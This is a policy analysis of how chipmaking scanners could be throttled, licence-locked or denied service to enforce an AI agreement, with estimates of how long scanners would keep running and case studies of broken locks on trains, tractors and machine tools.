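A limit of 2.5 nm is also too lenient for an AI agreement, because the NXT:1980i already has that overlay. Of the 343 scanners that Brown and Khan count, throttling to 2.5 nm would affect mainly the 28 most advanced. Chinese fabs seem to make 7 nm chips with scanners of about this quality, although ChinaTalk's engineer expected the restrictions to hold China at 14 nm. A useful limit would have to make overlay considerably worse than 2.5 nm but leave the scanner good enough for 28 nm chips, since a scanner that couldn't make those would be about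 as useless to its owner as one that didn't run.

Throttling is more promising if it is in place before the breakout. Under an AI agreement, a declared factory could run its scanners with poor overlay while it made only ordinary chips. Inspectors with the right equipment could check this themselves by measuring test wafers. The state would then begin its breakout with scanners that couldn't print AI chips at a reasonable yield. Unplugging the scanners wouldn't fix the overlay, so its engineers would have to repair it before production could start.

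A vendor could also combine throttling with an expiring licence, so that a scanner would lose accuracy instead of stopping when its licence lapsed. A failed renewal would then do little harm to a fab that makes 28 nm chips, which would remove much of the objection to short licences. Fabs that legitimately make advanced chips would still suffer whenever a licence lapsed by mistake.

One objection is that skilled engineers could restore the accuracy. A commenter on the ChinaTalk article wrote that China has people "capable of twiddling bits and restoring performance", and thought that even a complete secure boot system, which stops a machine from running altered software, would be "more of a speedbump than a roadblock".

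How much this objection matters depends partly on how the vendor worsens the overlay. If the update only withholds corrections, the remaining errors will be much the same from one wafer to the next, so the fab's own measuring machines can find them and its engineers can compensate for some of them. Errors that changed at random with each wafer would be harder to correct from outside the scanner, and the engineers would probably have to change its software. It would help them that they knew the hardware was capable of better and could measure every attempt at improvement.

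The comment may well be right that throttling would only delay the state, but a delay could be useful. By Brown and Khan's figures, the state loses up to 2.2 million AI chips for each month that 270 scanners can't make them. Throttling would be almost worthless if the state could restore the overlay in a week, but if that took a year, the other parties would have time to respond with sanctions or build up their own supply of chips. No public test shows whether the repair would take closer to a week or a year.

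### Signed software and physical possession

All three designs depend on software that the owner can't easily change. Otherwise an engineer could remove the code that carries out a shut-off command, checks a licence or worsens the overlay. The usual protection is a digital signature. The vendor uses a secret number, the private key, to produce a signature for each version of its software. The machine holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. If anyone changes one character of the software, the signature no longer matches.

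Secure boot applies this check every time a computer starts. The first program, stored where the owner isn't supposed to be able to alter it, checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running. If a check fails, the computer stops. The vendor can also sign licences that include the scanner's serial number and an expiry date, so an owner can't extend a licence or copy one from another machine.

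These measures make tampering much harder. An engineer who understood the software could otherwise edit it, but now has to steal the vendor's private key, find a mistake in the checking software, or interfere with the hardware that performs the check. Each takes rarer skills, and work on the hardware could damage a machine that the owner can't replace.

A scanner's owner can still tamper with a signature check, because the check runs on a computer on the owner's premises. The owner can open that computer, study it and eventually replace it. Owners of tractors, trains and machine tools have broken vendors' software locks with far fewer resources than a government would have.

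The owner also has the advantage of time. While a scanner is connected, the vendor can fix flaws in its protections as soon as it learns of them. Once the owner disconnects the scanner, the vendor can no longer do this, and the owner's engineers have as long as they need to find a flaw. A state with 270 similar scanners could give up a few for study, and a method that worked on one would probably work on the rest. The state could also begin this work years before it left the agreement, if it could experiment without inspectors or ASML noticing.

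The vendor's best defence may be to keep something the scanner needs off the machine. A licence check runs on the scanner itself, so an engineer who can change its result has a fully working scanner. If the scanner also needed fresh calibration data every few weeks, and only ASML had the software to calculate it, an engineer who removed the check would still have to learn how to produce the data. That would be harder, although a fab's measuring machines and experienced staff would give the engineer a start. Remote disablement would then differ little from service withdrawal, because in both cases the owner would lack the knowledge to keep the scanner working.

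It is doubtful whether ASML could add strong protection to scanners it has already sold. Secure boot is only as trustworthy as the first program in the chain, which must be stored in hardware the owner can't alter. If an older scanner's computer lacks such hardware, engineers would have to install a new computer on site. The 45 or so oldest immersion scanners in Brown and Khan's count seem the least likely to have the hardware. The software on China's scanners may already be signed, but ChinaTalk's article doesn't settle this, because secure boot appears there only in the reader's comment, as something that might be tried.

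### The US rule on software keys

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, which took effect on 2 December 2024, treats software keys as exports. It covers keys that let a customer use software or hardware, and keys that renew an existing right to use it. A key for software gets the same export classification as the software it unlocks, and a key for hardware gets the classification of the related software. If a company needs the US government's authorisation to export a tool to a customer, it also needs authorisation to send that customer a key.

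For an expiring licence, the most important case is a customer whose status changes. Suppose a fab legally buys a tool that needs a new key every year, and the sale requires no export authorisation. Two years later, the US government puts the fab on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. The seller now needs authorisation to send the next key, even though the fab already has the tool. Without that authorisation, the current key expires and the tool stops working.

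If the seller did obtain an export authorisation when it sold the tool, that authorisation normally also covers the keys until it expires. It doesn't cover upgrades, and the government can exclude the keys or require separate approval for them.

The US government can therefore stop a tool from working by adding its owner to a list, but only if the seller built in a key that expires. The rule doesn't require companies to design their tools that way or to disable anything. A customer with a permanent key can keep using the tool, because the seller has nothing further to export. The agency gives chip-design software as its main example and doesn't mention scanners that need a renewal key.

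The rule doesn't cover keys that unlock dormant functions in a product the customer already uses. The agency already had policies for these, which vary by type of product. This exception could matter for overlay throttling, since a key that restored a scanner's original accuracy would arguably unlock a dormant function. The agency adds that new features can change a product's classification, so a company couldn't assume that such a key was free of controls. It also asked for public comments on whether to address other kinds of keys and access controls. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which amended and clarified the rule, extended the comment deadline to March 2025. The paragraph on software keys was still in the regulations in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Transfer of access information and export, reexport, and transfer (in-country)*.

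Separate provisions of the December rule restrict software that would make DUV scanners more useful. One covers software designed or modified to increase the number of wafers that certain DUV scanners process per hour by more than 1 percent. ChinaTalk's engineer had pointed out a few months earlier that US limits applied to overlay but not to throughput, and this provision partly closed that gap. Other provisions cover design software for multipatterning and programs that calculate the best mask patterns for DUV lithography.

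Fedasiuk and Torres describe the rule as restricting software that could "jailbreak" DUV scanners for multipatterning. This is a loose summary, since the provision on scanner software concerns speed and doesn't mention breaking locks. They call the rule a meaningful speed bump but don't think it is enough, because China has plenty of scanners and a strong software industry. An export rule can stop a foreign company from selling such software to a Chinese fab, but it can do little to stop a Chinese engineer in Shanghai from writing it.

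It is also unclear how far the rule applies to ASML. The US government claims authority over many foreign-made chip tools because they contain American technology, but the December rule exempts certain tools that companies export from listed countries or from countries with equivalent controls. The agency describes the listed countries as members of international export control groups that can regulate these tools themselves, which fits both the Netherlands and Japan. If ASML's scanners used renewal keys, a key that ASML wrote in the Netherlands might therefore need Dutch rather than American approval.

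## Estimates of how long scanners run without the vendor

A vendor that can't stop a scanner with software can still refuse to send parts and engineers. The scanner then runs until a part its owner can't replace wears out, or until it drifts too far to print AI chips. Published estimates of how long this takes range from a few months to well over a year, and most either give no source or trace back to one person's opinion.

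### The parts that wear

A scanner can last for decades if its maker looks after it. ChinaTalk's engineer writes that ASML still supports machines it made thirty years ago. Without that support, a scanner's life depends on a fairly small set of parts that wear out or drift. In an immersion DUV scanner, the main ones are:

- The laser makes 193 nm light by firing thousands of electrical discharges a second through a chamber of high-pressure gas. The discharges eat away the electrodes, the gas gets dirty, and the light slowly damages the laser's windows and other optics.
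- The immersion hood feeds water under the lens and sucks it away again. Residue from the wafer's light-sensitive coating can build up on it, which leads to bubbles and stray particles.
- The wafer tables hold each wafer flat on thousands of tiny pins. A worn or dirty pin bends the wafer slightly, which blurs or shifts the pattern.
- The sensors measure where the wafer and the mask are. Some of them sit in the path of the water and the ultraviolet light, and they become less accurate as their coatings degrade.

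A dead laser stops the machine, whereas a worn table or sensor only makes it less accurate.

Parts wear out faster when the fab runs the machine harder. Makers rate laser chambers by the number of pulses they last, usually tens of billions. Suppose a chamber lasts 40 billion pulses. A laser that fires 6,000 pulses a second for 40 percent of the time produces about 76 billion a year, so it needs a new chamber roughly every six months. At half that pace, the chamber lasts about a year. An estimate in months therefore means little without an assumption about use, and none of the published estimates includes one or cites a lifetime for any particular part.

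The owner's engineers can clean a hood or change the laser gas, but they may struggle to predict failures. According to @lithos_graphein, immersion scanners generate machine data that the fabs running them can't see. Without that data, a fab might learn that a sensor was failing only when its wafers came out wrong.

### Why EUV scanners need the vendor more

An EUV scanner's light source causes much more wear to its own parts. It vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second, or about 1.6 trillion a year if it runs continuously. The droplets are only a quarter of the width of a human hair, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation*. The droplet generator pushes molten tin through a fine nozzle, which can clog. The collector, a large curved mirror that gathers the light, faces the exploding tin. Hydrogen gas keeps most of the debris off it, but some tin settles on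 the surface, so the mirror reflects less light. The scanner then processes fewer wafers per hour until engineers replace the collector.

The light in an EUV scanner travels through a vacuum. To reach many of the parts, engineers have to open the vacuum vessel, avoid contaminating it, and pump it out again before the scanner can run. An immersion scanner's laser is a separate unit, so engineers can work on it without disturbing the lenses.

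An owner also has few old machines to take parts from, because customers have decommissioned only 26 EUV scanners. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that physical access to an EUV scanner doesn't give its holder the maintenance skills needed to run it competitively. The paper is about copying the machine, but the point applies at least as well to keeping one running.

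There is no public figure for how long an EUV fleet would last without the vendor. It would very probably fail sooner than an immersion fleet, so a loss of service would hurt Taiwan, South Korea or the United States faster than China.

### Tracing the estimates

The best-known figure is the six-month maintenance interval that Fedasiuk and Torres, of the American Enterprise Institute, give for immersion scanners. Their only source is CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), which attributes the figure to one unnamed semiconductor manufacturing expert, so citing both think tanks adds no independent evidence.

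That person was also describing how often ASML services its machines, not how long they last, and a machine can keep running after it misses a service. CNAS claims that losing maintenance would "significantly degrade" the Chinese fleet in just a year, but it gives no source and doesn't say how many scanners would stop.

In 2024, ChinaTalk's engineer was more optimistic and expected the scanners that Dutch rules restricted to keep working "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond" if parts stopped coming at the end of 2024. This is compatible with the six-month figure, since a machine can miss a service and keep running. The engineer's estimate rests on long experience, but the article includes no failure data.

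In 2026, @lithos_graphein, apparently the same engineer, warned that if ASML had to abandon its scanners in China, a Chinese toolmaker would be free to service them. The 2024 article's prediction that all unsupported scanners would eventually stop therefore holds only if nobody else learns to service them.

The estimate most relevant to AI chips comes from *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. It says that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months. The article doesn't say who made this estimate or how. McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's servicing, but he doesn't say how long they would last.

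At the other extreme, according to the headline of a Russian article, *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов*, China's scanners will suffice for several years. The article bases this on how many chips the scanners could make and does not discuss wear.

Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* (August 2024) contains an earlier and much gloomier forecast, which the table lists with the others.

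| Source | Estimate | What it describes | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, 2024 | Months without maintenance, much longer before a spare part | Scanners still running | The author's experience |
| Tom's Hardware, 2024 | Possibly inoperable by 2025 | Scanners stopping | None |
| CNAS, 2025 | About six months | Time between services | One unnamed expert |
| CNAS, 2025 | One year | Significant degradation of the fleet | None |
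| American Enterprise Institute, 2026 | About six months | Time between services | CNAS |
| IO+, 2026 | 12 to 18 months | Falling yields | None |

CNAS, McGuire, and Fedasiuk and Torres all want governments to end servicing, so a short lifetime suits their case, while @lithos_graphein opposes ending it. Together, the estimates suggest most immersion scanners would still be running six months after ASML left, and many would be printing noticeably worse after a year or so. They give almost no information about the second year.

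### The warning of August 2024

Tom's Hardware warned that without maintenance and spare parts, ASML's NXT:2000i and better models might become inoperable by 2025, and SMIC could lose its 7 nm and 5 nm production in the coming year. The article was responding to a Bloomberg report that ASML's Dutch licences covering parts and servicing for these machines were expiring.

SMIC did not lose vendor support. McGuire testified in November 2025 that foreign toolmakers still had staff on site at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei, and that SMIC's most advanced fab had kept expanding and improving its yields. A month later, CNAS wrote that ASML was still actively servicing machines in China. @lithos_graphein's estimate of 350 working scanners came a year after that.

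ASML never left, so this doesn't show that the scanners can run without it. The rules that followed still let the company provide basic maintenance and barred only upgrades that would materially improve performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. The forecast was wrong about what the Dutch government would do, and its claim about the machines remains untested.

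One restriction did take effect. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2024 that the company could service a limited number of restricted systems, "but not with U.S. content", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. Because Cymer's light sources are American, this could have been a partial test of how long scanners run without full vendor support, but it isn't clear which parts the restriction covered in practice or whether ASML found substitutes.

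### A fleet that halves

With so little data, the best anyone can do is to assume a failure rate and see what follows. The simplest assumption is that a fixed share of the remaining scanners fails in each period:

N(t) = N₀ × 0.5^(t/h)

Here N₀ is the number of scanners at the start, N(t) is the number left after time t, and h is the time in which half of them fail. If there are 270 scanners at the start and half of those remaining fail each year, 135 are left after one year, about 68 after two and about 34 after three.

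Suppose the breakout state wants to make a million AI chips a year. That is an arbitrary target, but a substantial one. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, the co-host Aqib Zakaria puts China's entire stock of domestically designed AI chips at the equivalent of roughly a million Nvidia H100s. If one NXT:1980i can support 100,000 chips a year, as Brown and Khan estimate, the state needs ten scanners. The time until only ten are left is:

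t = h × log₂(270/10) ≈ 4.75 × h

The fleet can sustain a million chips a year for about 4.8 years if h is one year, and for about 2.4 years if h is six months.

These figures make service withdrawal look slow, and they still flatter it, because the fleet makes far more than a million chips a year while it is dying. At the start, 270 scanners could support 27 million a year. Adding up the output over the fleet's whole decline gives:

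total chips = N₀ × (h / ln 2) × chips per scanner per year

The scanners would produce about 39 million chips in total if half of those remaining failed every year, and 19 million if half failed every six months. To hold the total below one million, half would have to fail every nine days, which is faster than anyone claims they would fail without maintenance.

A 7 nm wafer takes around three months to make, so the state would have to wait that long for its first chips. This delay wouldn't prevent a breakout, because even if the number of working scanners halved every month, 34 would still be running when the first wafers were finished.

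### How solid the 100,000 figure is

All the figures above scale with Brown and Khan's estimate of output per scanner, but Lianhe Zaobao's account of their report doesn't include the yield or the number of exposures behind that estimate.

A rough check suggests that it is physically possible. A 7 nm wafer needs about 100 passes through a scanner, counting repeated exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres give a ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year for an immersion scanner, so one scanner doing all 100 passes on each wafer could finish 24,000 wafers a year. Each wafer would then have to yield only about four Ascend 910C chips. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest dies a scanner can print, and a 910C uses two, so even a very poor yield would be enough.

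The actual limit is probably higher, because older scanners can print the coarse layers. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that making 7 nm chips takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV. If only those 34 steps needed an immersion scanner, one machine could support about 70,000 wafers a year.

Actual production is far lower. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, which is enough for 800,000 of its 910C chips. At Brown and Khan's rate, eight scanners could print that many dies. China has hundreds of scanners, and although many of them make phone chips, memory or ordinary 28 nm chips, something other than lithography must be limiting Huawei's output. Brown largely confirms this in his interview with ChinaTalk. He and Khan calculated how much the scanners could produce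 if China also mastered etching and deposition (adding new material). He thinks China will master both, but it hasn't yet.

100,000 chips per scanner is therefore an upper estimate for a breakout in the near future. The table shows what happens if the true figure is lower.

| Chips per scanner per year | Scanners needed for a million a year | Time until too few remain (h = 1 year) | Time until too few remain (h = 6 months) | Total chips (h = 1 year) | Total chips (h = 6 months) |
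|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 4.8 years | 2.4 years | 39 million | 19 million |
| 50,000 | 20 | 3.8 years | 1.9 years | 19 million | 9.7 million |
| 25,000 | 40 | 2.8 years | 1.4 years | 9.7 million | 4.9 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 3.9 million | 1.9 million |

Cutting output per scanner by nine-tenths greatly shortens the period, but the state still makes about two to four million chips in total. The bottom row also understates the state's position if output is low because other equipment, rather than scanners, is scarce. Many scanners would then be idle or doing other work, and the state could lose most of them before its AI chip output fell.

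### Failures that come together

The halving formula assumes that a scanner is as likely to fail in its first month without support as in its thirtieth. But few parts that wear out fail early, and many fail at around the same age. Most of the 270 scanners arrived in 2024 and 2025, so parts across much of the fleet could reach that age together, although fabs replace them at different times.

Suppose no scanner fails in the first year and all fail, at an even rate, during the second. The fleet then drops to ten machines after just under two years instead of 4.8. But the average scanner still runs for a year and a half, so the fleet makes about 40 million chips in total, almost the same as before. The total depends on the average life of a scanner and hardly at all on how failures are spread over time. If failures are bunched together, the other parties to the agreement benefit only because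 production ends sooner.

If all the scanners shared a single weakness, such as needing a calibration tool that only ASML's engineers carried, they might all become useless for 7 nm chips within a few months of each other. The state's planners might not know about the weakness until the scanners began to fail, so it would be risky for them to rely on their own estimates of how long the scanners would run.

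### Spares, donors and idle machines

The owner can also slow the decline, for example by stripping broken scanners for parts. Suppose a scanner has five kinds of critical part, each equally likely to fail, and stops working when any one fails. Each broken scanner then has four good parts. If engineers could swap parts perfectly, a fleet that would have halved every six months would instead halve every two and a half years, and would take almost 12 years to fall from 270 working scanners to ten.

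Real engineers would do much worse, because transplanted parts need careful alignment. Stripping also fails if one kind of part causes most of the stoppages. If every scanner stopped because its laser chamber wore out, there would be no working chambers to salvage. Still, many machines could supply parts. ChinaTalk's engineer says that most spare parts are common to the restricted and unrestricted models, and Tom's Hardware notes that NXT:1980Di machines are readily available second-hand.

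A state that plans to leave the agreement can buy spares in advance, and it needs few if it runs only a small number of scanners. On the illustrative figures for laser chambers, 270 scanners running at full capacity would use about 500 chambers a year, which would be hard to stockpile without ASML noticing. Ten scanners would use about 20 a year, so a hundred chambers would last them five years, if the chambers survive storage. The state may also stockpile whole scanners. According to IO+, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough DUV scanners for three years of expansion.

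The state could also run only ten scanners at a time and keep the other 260 in reserve. If scanners wear mainly through use, and running machines fail at the rate that halves a fleet every six months, the 270 machines would last more than 19 years. The real figure would be much lower, because seals, optics and electronics also age in storage. Still, the 2.4-year figure assumes that the state runs every scanner at once, in which case it would be making chips much faster than a million a year.

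### Overlay and the other machines

Scanners also lose overlay accuracy before they stop working, and the NXT:1980i has little accuracy to spare, which favours the other parties to the agreement. Suppose that half the scanners fail each year and that the yield of the surviving ones also halves each year. Output then halves every six months and falls below a million chips a year after 2.4 years, compared with 4.8 years if yield stays constant. This assumes a faster decline than IO+'s estimate, in which yields begin to suffer only after a year or more. A fab could reduce the yield loss by saving its most accurate scanners for the dozen or so critical layers and using the rest for coarser ones.

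The most important correction to these estimates may be for the other machines in the fab, since a government that cut off lithography service would presumably cut off service for those too. Five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, according to McGuire, who thinks a fab with only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips. American toolmakers have already stopped servicing China's advanced fabs, both on site and remotely. Those fabs have kept running, but with continued help from ASML and from Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron, and that help would also end in a full embargo.

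A fab can't make more chips than its scarcest type of machine allows. If China's etching machines limited it to two million AI chips a year when it left the agreement, and half of the remaining machines failed each year, output would fall to a million chips a year after one year, however many scanners were still running. Total output over the whole decline would be about 2.9 million chips instead of 39 million. Chinese companies are better at making etching and deposition machines than scanners, though, and every one they install weakens this limit.

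## Software locks broken on tractors, trains and machine tools

Estimates of how long scanners would last without ASML assume the scanners will start. If ASML had also locked them, through a shut-off command or an expired licence, the owner would first have to break the lock. There is no public record of anyone trying this on a scanner, but owners and thieves have tried it on trains, farm machinery and machine tools.

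### Locks that outsiders broke

The best-documented case began in Poland in spring 2022, when an independent repair company called SPS finished overhauling a passenger train and couldn't make it move. The train was one of eleven that the Polish manufacturer Newag had built for a regional operator, Lower Silesian Railways. Newag had also wanted the overhaul contract, but SPS had offered to do the work for about $5.5 million, some $750,000 less than Newag. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), SPS's mechanics followed Newag's 20,000 pages of instructions and the on-board computer showed that the train was ready, but the motors got no power. A second train failed the same way. Soon the railway was missing its six longest trains, and SPS faced penalties of over $1,000 for each day a train stood idle. Newag attributed the stoppage to a "safety system" that wasn't in the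 instructions.

SPS searched the web for Polish hackers and hired three people from a group called Dragon Sector. Two of them, Michał Kowalczyk and Sergiusz Bazański, had hacked Toshiba laptops, and the third, Jakub Stępniewicz, knew industrial automation. The three had a train that wouldn't move, two spare on-board computers and some of the computer maker's programming tools, but no documentation for the computer. One spare stopped responding during their experiments. The other burnt out the day before their deadline, so they had to make one working computer out of the two.

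The team compared trains that ran with trains that didn't and traced the fault to a few stored settings. They got the first train going 48 minutes before the railway's representatives were due at the workshop. The analysis had taken two months, according to *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

The team needed months more to find out what had locked the trains. Some locked after standing for ten days in a competitor's workshop, and others after someone replaced a certain component. One was set to fail after a million kilometres. Another had a date lock, apparently meant for November 2021, that triggered a year late because of a programming mistake. The team examined 29 trains from several operators and found undocumented functions in 24 of them. They also wrote a tool to remove the locks, and BadCyber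 reports that it worked on every disabled train they used it on.

Newag has denied that its software contains any such locks. Dragon Sector took its findings to the Polish authorities in 2022, and Gizmodo reported that Newag threatened to sue the group while Poland's competition office investigated Newag. *Locks in Newag trains* (Kowalczyk, 2025), a conference talk, described a lawsuit against the team that was still going on that May.

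These locks resemble an expiring licence more than a shut-off command, because a train could lock itself without any message from outside, so cutting its connection would not have prevented the lock. Even so, three outsiders without documentation defeated the locks in about two months, and their tool then let others unlock trains without repeating that work. BadCyber reports that almost every train had a different version of the software, so small differences between machines didn't offer much protection. The owner of 270 scanners might likewise have to defeat a licence lock only once.

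The lock on replaced components would particularly interest ASML. If it tied each important part to one scanner, the owner couldn't move a good laser or sensor from a broken machine to a working one without breaking that lock too. On the trains, though, it was no harder to remove than the others.

In 2022, at the DEF CON hackers' conference in Nevada, a security researcher who calls himself Sick Codes demonstrated a jailbreak (a way round the manufacturer's restrictions) for the touchscreen computers in John Deere tractors. He had spent several months experimenting on displays from different models, according to Gizmodo Australia. He first got the access that Deere gives its dealers, including over 1.5 gigabytes of logs for diagnosing faults. He then altered the electronics to gain full control of the computer, and ran a farm-themed version of the video game Doom on it. According to The Drive,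 two of Deere's most widely used displays contain this type of computer.

In a statement that WIRED (2022) added to its article, Deere replied that Sick Codes had needed invasive physical access and had taken equipment apart. Needing such access would be a reasonable defence against a thief with only a few minutes, but a state would have as much access as it liked to its own lithography scanners. Sick Codes doubted that Deere could fully fix the flaws without encrypting the computer's whole disk, which would take a major redesign and probably wouldn't reach existing tractors. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, reported that Deere had fixed some of the flaws he showed a year earlier. After news of the first train repair got out, a Newag software update removed a hidden sequence of button presses that could unlock the trains. Vendors can make such changes only while their machines still accept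 updates.

The Deere jailbreak is weaker evidence than the Polish case because Sick Codes controlled only a display and had not been asked to revive a disabled tractor. iFixit campaigns for the right to repair, but its *Playing Doom on a John Deere (And Why It Matters)* conceded that running a game on a Deere monitor was a long way from replacing the tractor's software.

### Locks that held

After capturing the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in March 2022, Russian troops took 27 machines worth almost $5 million from Agrotek, a company that sold John Deere machinery there. Some went to Chechnya, over 700 miles away, where the thieves found they couldn't use them because someone had locked them remotely, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. GPS signals placed these machines in the village of Zakhan Yurt.

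The story depends on one unnamed Ukrainian businessman, and reports that repeat it differ on important details. Farm Equipment credits Agrotek with the lock, while LADbible (2022) credits John Deere. *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) states only that the lock disabled some of the 27 machines. CNN's source said the thieves were trying to break the locks, but it isn't clear whether they succeeded.

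If the source was right, the lock made the stolen machinery useless to the thieves for at least a short time. DW, the German broadcaster, put the price of one combine harvester at $300,000. But the thieves had apparently left the machines' communication links working during a long journey. A government planning a breakout would disconnect its scanners beforehand. It would also have engineers who had run the machines for years, which the looters in Chechnya presumably didn't.

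Machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes, have had locks against theft and smuggling for longer. American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs* reports that Marubeni Citizen-Cincom began fitting some exported machines with motion detectors in 2001, and that Yamazaki Mazak, a Japanese manufacturer, later did the same. If a machine detects that it has been moved, it stops working until the manufacturer unlocks it. The article describes these locks as a way to keep advanced tools from people who would make parts for nuclear weapons.

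*High precision machines cannot move without the permission of the manufacturer* (2017), a blog post about a forum discussion, describes a company that bought eight milling machines from Mori Seiki and moved them to another of its plants, where such a lock stopped them from working. A commenter in *North Korea owes its nukes to the amazing, flexible CNC mill*, who seems to mean the same eight machines, wrote that unlocking them would take a month. Neither source is strong. The lock held, but this lawful owner had little reason to try to break it, because it could wait for the machines to be unlocked. A state that had just left an AI agreement couldn't expect ASML to unlock its scanners, so it would have more reason to try.

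There is also some evidence that locks deter smugglers. A Russian supplier told an undercover journalist that it asks whether a machine has location tracking before agreeing to import it. The supplier said it would turn down the order if the manufacturer could see that the machine was going to Russia, because nobody would be able to activate it. But it also said that its richest clients had found specialists who could disable the trackers. Another Russian company offered to do this for between $5,600 and $11,200, which is little compared with the cost of a good machine tool, though the offer doesn't prove that the company could do it.

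### Western machine tools in Russian arms plants

Russia has kept many Western machine tools running since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which might suggest that it is good at breaking locks. StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, reports in *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) that Ukrainian military intelligence identified nearly 1,400 of these tools at more than 160 Russian weapons plants. It estimates that over 80 percent of them arrived before the invasion.

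A relocation lock disables a machine only if it is moved. Most of these tools were already inside the factories that now use them for the war, so there was no move to detect. Scanners in a declared chip factory would also be in place already on the day of a breakout, so a relocation lock wouldn't stop the factory from switching them to AI chips. The lock might still be worth having, because Brown and Khan warn that a company could move scanners from one plant to another.

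Russia got many of the newer tools by hiding the buyer from the manufacturer. *War Machine* (2024), an investigation by the American non-profit C4ADS, traces new and second-hand machines through brokers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 Russia imported at least 6.4 billion roubles' worth of computer-controlled machine tools and components, according to IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024). If a manufacturer believes the broker's story, it supplies a valid activation key, so the buyer doesn't need to break the lock.

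Manufacturers might have been able to do more. Kamil Galeev, founder of the research group Rhodus, told IStories that many of them can access their machines in real time and often withhold the activation key until after installation. He thought an attack on the software would be a critical moment for Russia's stock of machinery. However, IStories and StateWatch report no case of a manufacturer shutting down a machine at a Russian arms plant.

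DMG Mori, the German-Japanese company whose tools Ukrainian intelligence found most often, may not have been able to disable its machines remotely. In spring 2023 it told the Financial Times that it was still developing a way to track machines and disable them if someone used them to make weapons, according to Agentstvo's *Russian military-industrial complex continued receiving German machine tools* (2023). The company has since said it is fitting more machines with devices to guard against unauthorised relocation.

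The Russian machines are therefore poor evidence that states can break locks, because in most of the known cases either nothing triggered the lock or the manufacturer had supplied the key. They better support the claim that a vendor needs a working disabling switch before a crisis starts. DMG Mori was still developing one a year into the war, when most of the machines were already out of its reach.

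### Attempts that nobody hears about

The public record of attempts to break locks is biased toward successes, because people who succeed can give conference talks and win customers, while those who fail usually pay the manufacturer and say nothing. The failure of SPS's own mechanics became known only because Dragon Sector later succeeded. If Dragon Sector had needed one more day, the railway would probably have dropped SPS and let Newag restart the trains, and few people outside Poland would have heard of the locks.

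Some successes stay hidden too. An arms plant that unlocked a German milling machine would have reason to keep quiet, since publicity would help the manufacturer improve the lock and might bring sanctions. The same goes for whoever was working on the harvesters in Chechnya. Private lock-breakers also risk being sued, as Dragon Sector was, so some capable people probably never try. Engineers unlocking scanners on their government's orders wouldn't face that legal risk.

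For these reasons, nobody can work out a success rate from the published cases. They do show that small teams can sometimes break the locks that manufacturers put on expensive machines, and for a state this may be enough. Suppose a team has only a 20 percent chance of breaking a particular lock. If a state sets ten teams to work and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

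1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Treating the ten teams' chances as independent overstates the chance that at least one succeeds. All ten would face the same lock, and if it had no flaw that anyone could find, they would all fail. Still, a government needs only one success and can pay for many attempts, whereas a repair company can afford one.

### How a scanner differs from a train

Dragon Sector was helped most by having the machine in its possession. A breakout state would also have the machines it needed to unlock, and about 270 scanners of the same type to practise on. Its engineers would start with more knowledge than the Polish team did, since many of them would have worked with these scanners every day. Chinese engineers already know something about ASML's machines, though how much is a separate question.

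The locks that outsiders have broken were also fairly weak. BadCyber mentions no digital signature that stopped the team from changing the trains' software, and Sick Codes thought Deere's displays lacked full disk encryption. ASML's protections could be as weak, or much stronger. Newag built its locks to defeat workshop mechanics, whereas a vendor designing a lock for an AI agreement would know that a government might attack it. A scanner with secure boot and strong encryption would be harder to break into than the trains or the tractor displays.

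Dragon Sector could also easily tell whether it had succeeded, by seeing whether the train moved, and it could do many of its tests on a desk, with the computer out of the train. A scanner that starts up may still be useless for making AI chips. Machine tools work to about a micron, or 1,000 nanometres, while the overlay of an NXT:1980i is 2.5 nm, about 400 times finer. After removing a lock, engineers would have to expose wafers, measure the errors and check that the layers still lined up. Fabs have the instruments for this, so the extra checks would slow the engineers down but not necessarily stop them.

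The accuracy a scanner regained after its lock was broken would depend on what the lock had done to it. The trains' driving software was intact, and they ran normally once the settings were right. If ASML's lock only stopped a scanner from running, removing it should likewise make the correction software and calibration data usable again, unchanged. If ASML had deleted the corrections, or had never stored them on the machine, the engineers would have to produce them themselves.

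Anyone trying to unlock a disabled lithography scanner would also have fewer outside experts to call on. The trains' computers used a type of processor that is common in cars, but the team still had to improve its analysis software before it could read the code. Experts on machine tools are easier to find, because Fanuc of Japan and Siemens of Germany sell control systems to many manufacturers. One Russian customer chose Fanuc because specialists were easier to find, according to Steblivskyi and Liemienov's *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia*. Hardly anyone outside ASML is likely to have worked on the source code of its scanners. A state couldn't hire such people through a web search, though it could try to recruit the few who exist or steal the code.

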